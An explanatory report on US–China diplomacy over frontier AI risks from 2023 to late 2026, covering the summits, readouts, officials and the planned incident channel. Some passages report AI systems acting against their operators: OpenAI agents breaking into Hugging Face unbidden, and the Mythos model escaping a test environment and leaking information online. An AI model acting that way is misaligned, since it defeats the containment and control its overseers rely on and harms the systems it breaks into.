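# Diplomacy between the United States and China over the risks of advanced AI models

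## Who speaks for each government on AI, and about which risks?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the two governments have talked on and off about their dangers since 2023. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious event involving an AI model. The agreement still stood at the start of December 2026, though the two countries remained rivals. Trump and Xi had met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. A fourth meeting was due in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

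| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | President Joe Biden and Xi meet in Woodside, California, and agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first such talks, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and reach a trade deal |
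| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing, where he and Xi agree to open a government dialogue on AI |
| 8 September 2026 | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models |
| 20 September 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discuss AI in New York |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the two sides agree on the dialogue and the incident channel |
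| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| December 2026 | Fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year due, in Miami |

### Frontier models, and how far apart the two countries are

The talks concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, and the two governments define the frontier differently. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis of the agencies involved on each side, describes an American executive order of June 2026. The order provides for a classified test of a model's hacking ability, which helps national security agencies decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. In China, according to the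 same analysis, no body has clear power to judge the risks of frontier models. The closest thing to an official list of those risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025.

The two governments even use different names for the technology. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has officially called AI "super intelligence" (SI), though it doesn't use the term to mean a system beyond human ability. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "AI" throughout its own list of what the two sides had settled, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

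*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described China in September as slightly behind the United States in cutting-edge AI models. Its examples of the most powerful models were Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is weak evidence because it is a reporters' summary of a common view, not a measurement. The perceived gap still helps to explain the mood of the talks. Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up, and George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington as trying to widen the gap.

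### Four risks under one name

Officials on both sides tend to speak of AI risk as if it were a single thing. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for joint work against the "security risks" of AI and for AI to stay under human control. This wording comes from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, whose account Xiong (2026) reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In September, Bessent told reporters that an alert system proposed by the United States would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he gave no more detail. These broad phrases cover at least four different dangers.

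The most familiar risk is probably misuse by non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting for no government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations. The model does what its user wants, but the user wants to break into a bank's computers or make a biological weapon. Either state could be a victim. Before the May 2026 summit, analysts named cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons among the worries that Trump and Xi shared, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

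A model can also act against the intentions of the people who operate it. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being sent by a gang or hostile state. After an event like that, the developer's own engineers know what happened, and another government can find out only if the developer or the developer's government chooses to explain.

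Military use covers what a state deliberately does with AI in autonomous weapons, targeting or the command of nuclear forces. The Lima understanding of November 2024 falls into this category. As of July 2026, Asia Society counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

One government can mistake the other's test, accident or crime problem for an attack even when no AI model is faulty. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system with named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, especially when the danger is miscalculation.

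These risks are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in Virginia shuts down a port in China. Criminals may have rented the agent, it may have strayed from a legitimate job, or American forces may have sent it. Chinese officials would not know which in the first few hours, and what they need from Washington (police help, a technical explanation, or an end to the operation) depends on the answer. Acting on a wrong guess may do more damage than the shutdown itself.

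Loose language also causes problems in calmer moments. Asia Society warns that the two sides will talk past each other if one takes "AI safety" to mean defence against hacking and the other takes it to mean access to models for testing. There are already signs of this. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, which can sound in Washington like a request for American technology.

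### Who acts for the United States

Trump decides the American position. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the relationship between the two presidents now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump is also much less worried about the dangers of AI than his officials are. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted in September that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and in Shenzhen he spoke against global rules for the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Anyone in Beijing who reads Bessent's statements on shared risks therefore has to judge how far they bind Trump.

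Bessent has been the American lead in 2026. Asia Society attributes this to his long-standing interest in AI and to the president's having authorized him to run the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and his staff is small for the number of agencies it has to coordinate.

Much of the US government's technical knowledge of advanced AI is in the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. CAISI has more experience with this testing than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a model's release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his earlier work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI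 to pause publication of its evaluations. Commerce also runs export controls, which ban sales abroad or require licences for them, in this case mainly for AI chips. The department best able to explain model testing to Chinese officials therefore also restricts China's chip supply, which is unlikely to make talks easier.

The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has worked mainly on promoting American AI and has paid little attention to the governance of frontier models. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, which would be the natural place for talks on military use. The department's special envoy for emerging technology helped lead the American side in Geneva in 2024, but its role in the talks ended when the administration changed. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department are less directly involved, though the NSA will insist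 on a say in how the government assesses models, and the Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in classified settings since April 2024.

### Who acts for China

Xi makes the final decisions in Beijing, and he has consistently said in public that AI must remain under human control. The most visible official below him is He Lifeng, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body. He oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States, which makes him Bessent's counterpart.

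China's foreign ministry speaks publicly for the government on AI. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced in May 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, in a briefing published on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters on the results of the September visit (Wang 2026, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*). Asia Society judges, however, that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI at home, and that it depends heavily on outside scholars. The commerce ministry has stronger tools, including its own export controls, but in sensitive cases the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, can step in and override it.

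Most of the officials who would have to carry out a Chinese promise on AI work outside the agencies that negotiate it. The Cyberspace Administration approves generative AI services for public use. The security ministries and the People's Liberation Army have much of the expertise on hacking. Asia Society identifies Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as someone who could likely get warnings about AI to the top leadership quickly. Many of these officials rarely meet Americans.

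China also has no counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of universities and laboratories that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Asia Society finds a wider "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who understand the models are not the people who can commit the state.

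### What it means that finance and trade officials lead

Bessent and He got this job largely because they were already negotiating with each other on trade. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named He as China's representative for further trade talks, and Bessent and the trade representative Jamieson Greer as the United States' representatives. AI was added to the agenda later. By 21 September 2026 the same economic and trade teams were discussing it in their consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

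This arrangement has an advantage that the 2024 Geneva talks lacked, because both men are senior, know each other, and have influence with their presidents on the subject that matters most to the relationship. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from the two teams that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing wanted another way to stabilise the overall relationship. Asia Society takes a less favourable view of the American side and describes the Geneva channel as staffed by generalists. On either account, the officials who attended could get little done afterwards.

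The drawback is that the two governments now negotiate over AI alongside tariffs, soybeans and chips. A negotiator can hold back on one to gain on another, and a quarrel over tariffs could stop an unrelated conversation about bioweapons. Negotiators may also leave AI until later. Chen told Ng in Shenzhen that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that both sides may prefer to start with something easy.

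The choice of officials also affects which risks get priority. A finance minister has good reason to care about criminals who use AI to attack banks. Neither Bessent nor He oversees the military or intelligence agencies, so military uses of AI are largely outside their authority. The two armed forces are pursuing a separate agreement on crisis communication.

### How the two governments communicate

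These exchanges differ in who hears them and whom they bind. A speech is open to everyone and commits mainly the speaker. For example, Bessent spoke to an American audience at the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, and Beijing could read his remarks the next morning. He said that the two countries would keep competing over AI and must still work together to reduce its risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

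A memorandum between governments is a written text that usually has less force than a treaty. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude one on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. (The word has a second use, for a paper that a president addresses to his own agencies. Foreign governments read those as well, but as bystanders.)

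After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two can differ a good deal. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two readouts from the May 2026 summit and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Beijing presented the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had still not issued a matching statement by July. In Xinhua's Shenzhen account, Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", and says nothing about danger. The account is better evidence of what Beijing chose to print than of what Trump stressed in the meeting.

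Official dialogue, or Track 1, means talks between serving officials who speak for their governments, such as the 2024 meeting in Geneva. In its September list, the Chinese ministry promised the next exchange for November 2026, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen two days later does not mention it.

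Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials and company staff, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit their governments. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that an informal network of such meetings at think tanks and universities was already active before the Washington summit. In one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines that AI should not cross. These meetings build relationships that official talks will need. American officials had made little use of these relationships by July 2026. Asia Society found that they, including CAISI's staff, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

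The incident channel is meant to be a direct line for urgent messages between named offices, outside scheduled meetings. As of mid-November, according to EconoTimes, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

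## What did the first official talks achieve in 2023 and 2024?

The idea of an emergency line for AI is older than the 2026 agreement. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister already seemed convinced that their countries needed one, according to The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Neither government mentioned such a line in its readout, and the presidents announced only that their governments would talk about AI. Over the next twelve months, officials met once and the presidents agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

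### Woodside, November 2023

The official accounts of the Woodside meeting say little about AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives it one sentence, in which the leaders affirm the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks alongside a working group on drugs and does not state their purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the result modest and noted that nobody had explained the talks' format or what they would cover.

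The two texts also differ in subject. The White House wrote about the dangers of AI, while in the Chinese account Xi named AI, alongside climate change, as a new field of common interest. He then complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden had signed an order restricting American investment in China's AI industry three months earlier, so Beijing had a grievance about AI as well as an interest in cooperation.

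Biden listed the talks third among the summit's results, after cooperation against fentanyl and renewed military contacts. He told reporters that experts would meet to work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). His officials had hoped for more on keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but the summit set up no formal discussions on it, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, which cites New York Times reporting. Biden's aides said instead that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, would keep talking with Wang Yi.

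### Geneva, May 2024

The two foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal talks on AI. Before the meeting, a senior White House official said it would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and would not aim for any particular result, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Chinese foreign ministry gave a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

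That last item gave China a chance to bring up export controls, which American officials tried to rule out beforehand. Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that one official said American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation" and that the talks would not promote joint research.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led an American delegation of officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science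 and of industry, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, observed a week later that these were mid-level officials and that both governments had set low expectations.

Even so, the Americans arrived with high hopes, four people who attended told The Times. They wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control, but the Chinese officials treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls. The Chinese side asked Washington to reverse its tightening of limits on technology sales and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). American officials had publicly ruled out both the day before.

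The two governments published separate readouts rather than a joint statement, and the table below compares them. The American column comes from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese column follows CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English version on the Chinese government's website.

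| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meeting | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Who should shape global rules | A "global consensus", with no institution named | The United Nations, as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
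| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Washington objected to how China uses AI, while Beijing objected to US limits on what it can buy or build. Beijing was fairly clearly referring to the chip controls, which it had attacked before. Watson did not explain which misuse she meant, as Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Geopolitechs guesses that she meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. An American official had said before the meeting that China's use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the safety of the United States and its allies, but that description could cover almost any use.

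In its readout of the talks, each government reported its own complaint but not the other's. The White House did not mention China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention the US complaint about the misuse of AI.

Neither published account of the Geneva meeting mentions military AI, although Brookings describes the meeting as focused on military applications. The subject may have come up in private. Before the meeting, an American official declined to say whether nuclear weapons would have priority.

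### Wrong officials or different aims?

A common explanation for the outcome of the Geneva talks is that the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy officials, a mismatch Brookings described. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives much the same account. A seemingly simple remedy is for both governments to send people who can understand each other to the next talks.

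The lists of participants only partly support this. The Chinese delegation included the Cyberspace Administration, which had by then issued the country's only hard national rules on AI, as well as the ministries of science and industry. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an August 2024 essay, acknowledged that the meeting had made room for agencies that actually govern the technology. Chhabra and Center, for their part, held policy jobs. The clearer mismatch was between the leaders, because Center and Chhabra specialised in technology and Yang specialised in America. (A list of agencies has limits as evidence, since a science ministry can send a diplomat from its international office.)

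The other explanation is that the two governments wanted different things. According to Project Syndicate, Beijing saw the talks as being about US–China relations first and AI second. Many Chinese experts thought the risks were distant, while export controls were already hurting their industry, and some suspected that American safety proposals were meant to keep China in second place. Sullivan similarly told The Times that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American initiative that would limit a capability as a trap.

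This second explanation fits the record better. Xi complained about export controls at Woodside, six months before Yang went to Geneva, and again in Lima six months afterwards. A delegation of Chinese engineers would presumably have had the same instructions. Beijing's choice of leader also looks more like a result of its aims than a cause of the failure, since a government that sees talks as part of a wider relationship will naturally send the head of its America department. Singer himself comes close to this view when he writes that the two sides expected different conversations.

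Choosing better-matched teams for another round would solve the problem unless it lay in the governments' aims, in which case one government had to change its position. Washington could have offered to relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but it rejected that trade in 2024, and Singer thinks it was right to do so. Without such an offer, Beijing had to decide for its own reasons that the risks were serious.

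Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told The Times that he doubts Chinese claims to be uninterested in the most general forms of AI and unaware of their risks. If he is right, some of the indifference Chinese officials showed in Geneva was a bargaining position. Sullivan offers a more charitable explanation, that Chinese leaders expected AI to spread through their economy as a practical tool, so losing control of it seemed less relevant to them. Both men served in the US government, which was disappointed with the Geneva talks, so their views of Chinese motives deserve some caution.

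Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, conceded that the meeting produced no significant results but said that the two sides had identified critical areas of risk for further work. Neither government published a list of those areas. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, said he wanted the dialogue to continue and suggested that the two countries discuss how each aligns its most advanced systems with human values. Geopolitechs reported that the two governments had agreed to a second round, but it did not take place. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety"), wrote in September 2026 that the last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024.

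### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. Early in 2024 the Assembly adopted the US resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote. China then led a resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity in a "non-discriminatory" environment.

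Neither government gave up much, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Neither had to license a chip, restrict a model or reveal a test result. The American text could describe good AI without naming anyone who misused it, and the Chinese text could call for fair access without mentioning American export controls. Both governments also benefited from the publicity because, as Project Syndicate noted, each wants the rest of the world to see it engaging in dialogue.

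China was more careful about texts that dealt with weapons. As of June 2024, it had declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on the responsible military use of AI, though more than 50 other governments supported it. That declaration isn't legally binding either, so its subject and American authorship were probably bigger obstacles than any legal duty.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the American election. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

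This time the two governments published the same commitment. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) gives it in the same words as the American text, except that the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. The White House added a sentence about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. The Chinese readout omitted this sentence, but the ministry's spokesperson included it a few hours later in a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Because the Geneva readouts had differed so much, this agreement on wording was itself an achievement.

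The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and it doesn't define human control. It doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence", and only its place in a paragraph about AI shows what the leaders had in mind.

The Lima statement leaves out much of what leads up to a decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, software could misread satellite data and report incoming missiles, leaving a president ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, which would satisfy the statement, but the false warning might have determined it. Software could also choose the targets and draw up the options from which a leader picks. The Times overstates the agreement by calling it a deal to keep AI out of nuclear "command and control", a term that normally includes the sensors and communications on which a decision depends.

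The sentence on nuclear weapons also does not cover conventional weapons, although an autonomous drone or warship could start a conflict that later turns nuclear. The sentence on prudent military development is relevant to this risk, but it mentions no specific weapon and prohibits nothing. The two governments did not reach an understanding on military decisions until November 2026.

### Why one sentence took more than a year

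Few people argue for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 the State Department was still pressing China and Russia to match it. Sullivan writes that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, especially on major security matters. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate understanding with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

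The second reason suggests that the drawback for China was diplomatic. Beijing may have hesitated to make a statement alongside the United States even if it had no wish to automate its nuclear forces. What changed its mind is unclear. When reporters in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

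It is also unclear how much Geneva contributed. After Woodside, Biden's aides had left the nuclear question to Sullivan and Wang, two senior political officials with direct access to their presidents. If they did most of the negotiating, the clearest result of the period came through a channel that relied little on technical expertise. That would count further against the idea that the talks needed better-matched experts, at least for a commitment this simple. Unofficial talks may also have helped. The long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University takes up new issues before governments have settled their positions, according to Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue*.

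### A promise that neither side could check

The Lima statement gave neither side a way to verify that the other was keeping to it. Neither readout provides for inspections, exchanges of data or even a follow-up meeting. Checking would be hard in any case. Sullivan points out that it is far harder to count algorithms, or discover everything one can do, than to count missiles and warheads. A satellite image may not show whether a launch system waits for a human order.

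This weakness is less serious than it would be in an arms control treaty. Brookings argues that the Lima statement was never a formal agreement, because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so regardless of the other. They negotiated over when and where to say it. A promise that both sides already want to keep needs less checking, but it also changes their behavior less. The argument is weaker in a crisis, when a government that feared a first strike on its leaders might be tempted to let a machine retaliate in their place. Its rival would have only the Lima statement as reassurance.

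Sullivan said at the time that there was no imminent danger of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI found it hard or impossible to agree on "basically anything" in the field. He has since called Lima "a breaking of the seal", and Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it a big victory for Biden. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, judges the results of the talks modest and Lima the most significant of them. That seems about right, since the statement showed that the two governments could agree on exact words about a military danger, but on a point where their interests already matched.

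Biden and Xi remained far apart where their interests clashed. At the same meeting, in Lima, Xi again criticized American technology controls. Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and Xi said no evidence supported the accusation. Disputes over hacking are among the first that more capable AI would make worse, and the meeting did nothing to settle this one.

The statement also depended on a president with two months left in office. When reporters asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out what the two leaders had discussed, he replied, "No, obviously not."

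## Why did talks lapse in 2025 and resume in 2026?

Sullivan later told The Times that he had advised Trump's incoming team to "really pick up that dialogue" on AI, but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. For more than a year afterwards, the two governments argued about chips and computing power but held no formal talks about the dangers of the models themselves.

The dialogue was already weak when Trump took office. A few months after Geneva, the United States organised a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Trump's officials therefore had little to lose by dropping the dialogue.

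### Two plans in July 2025

The new administration set out its priorities in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The introduction places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this with the space race. The chapter on diplomacy covers sales of American AI to allies, tighter export controls, and ways to counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations. It contains no proposal for talks with China.

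In the same chapter, the White House did acknowledge that the most powerful models might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It added that dangers in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. It told its agencies to test American models, check foreign ones for hidden back doors, and collect intelligence on frontier projects abroad, rather than treating these dangers as a reason to talk to the adversary.

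China published its own thirteen-point plan on 26 July, and Premier Li Qiang announced it at a conference in Shanghai, according to *Reading between the lines*, the Atlantic Council's comparison of the two documents. Most of the points in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) are about development, including data, energy use and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, asks governments to assess risks, share information about them and prepare emergency responses. An incident channel would fit easily there. But China addressed the plan to every country, with the UN as the "main channel", and asked governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", presumably including American chip controls.

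China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that month. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai, as China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported.

The two plans left little common ground, because Washington wanted to reduce Chinese influence in international bodies and Beijing was founding a new one. According to Geopolitechs, some analysts also feared that a dialogue between just two countries would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. But American indifference probably did more than any Chinese reluctance to keep the talks from resuming, since Xi soon suggested to Trump that their countries cooperate on AI.

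Unofficial talks continued throughout. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits them with producing a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors. Bessent chose the same subject for the official talks a few months later, although there is no sign that he took it from the scholars involved.

### What the leaders said at Busan

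Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions AI once, when Xi lists it with anti-money laundering and infectious diseases among areas with "good potential" for joint work. It records no reply from Trump about AI.

The American accounts do not mention AI risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) covers fentanyl, rare earths, soybeans and tariffs. Its closest item to AI is a one-year suspension of a rule that extended American export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

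Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025) is a transcript of Trump's remarks on the flight home. He said that he and Xi had discussed chips and that China would talk to the American chipmaker Nvidia about buying some, though not its new Blackwell models. He mentioned AI itself only as one of the industries drawing investment to the United States. He also said there were things "we could have discussed and we didn't".

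The only public mention of AI safety at Busan is therefore one item in a list. Xi may have said more in private, but Trump would probably have mentioned a serious conversation about AI, since he told reporters about other subjects on which the two leaders reached no agreement, such as the war in Ukraine.

Trump also announced that he would visit China in April 2026. The Iran war delayed the trip until May, and expectations for it had steadily fallen by then, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*. The delay mattered because in April Anthropic announced a model that alarmed both governments.

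### Mythos and the bankers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. Without human help, Mythos had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a software library for audio and video, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. It had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited version to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase so they could look for flaws in their own systems. The project had no Chinese members.

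The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury and warned them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) described the meeting as urgent, but many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry event. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

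The meeting seems to have changed Bessent's views. The Times reported that he came away "spooked" by the banks' weaknesses and advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. Technology companies objected, and the White House issued a memo to reassure them that any review would be voluntary.

On 24 April, seventeen days after Anthropic's announcement, a Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. The two sides would discuss how to coordinate on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors, according to Geopolitechs. The timing is good evidence that Mythos caused the change, and officials told The Times that it did. It also helped that a summit was already being prepared, and that the cabinet member most worried about Mythos happened to be the one who negotiated with China.

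America's short lead also gave Washington a reason to act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that Chinese models might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. If those estimates were right, controls on American models alone would keep such hacking ability away from criminals for a year at most.

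### Why both governments had reason to worry

Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, so a serious flaw in a popular program puts both countries at risk. Whoever finds the flaw first can report it so that the program's maintainers write a fix, or can keep it secret and use it to break in. Such an attack used to require skilled people and often months of work. A model like Mythos reduces the skill and time needed, but defenders still have to install each fix on every affected machine. Until they do, anyone with such a model can attack the machines that remain unfixed.

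Each government therefore gains if the other country's companies keep such models away from criminals. As Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote just before the summit, a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere. If only one country restricted access to its models, criminals could get an equivalent from the other. The problem is worse with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter. Developers cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Several of China's strongest models are open-weight.

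The two economies also depend on each other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an argument that a cyberattack on a large part of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic. American officials could therefore want China's factories to keep running out of self-interest alone.

### Why Beijing could see a weapon

These facts look different to China's government, whose companies cannot use the model. In April, analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC wrote that Glasswing's members would learn of flaws early and fix them quickly, while Chinese suppliers would have to find flaws on their own. They expected this to leave China's critical infrastructure exposed for longer, according to a translation by ChinaTalk.

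IDC's argument is partly overstated, because Chinese users can install a fix like anyone else once the maintainers of an open-source program such as FFmpeg publish it. But Mythos would not be checking software that only Chinese companies make. Anthropic also said that most of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired or that it could not yet disclose them. So for some time an American company knew of weaknesses in systems that China relies on. It had also been talking to the American government about the model's "offensive cyber capabilities", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A Chinese security official could reasonably wonder what else the company and the government had discussed.

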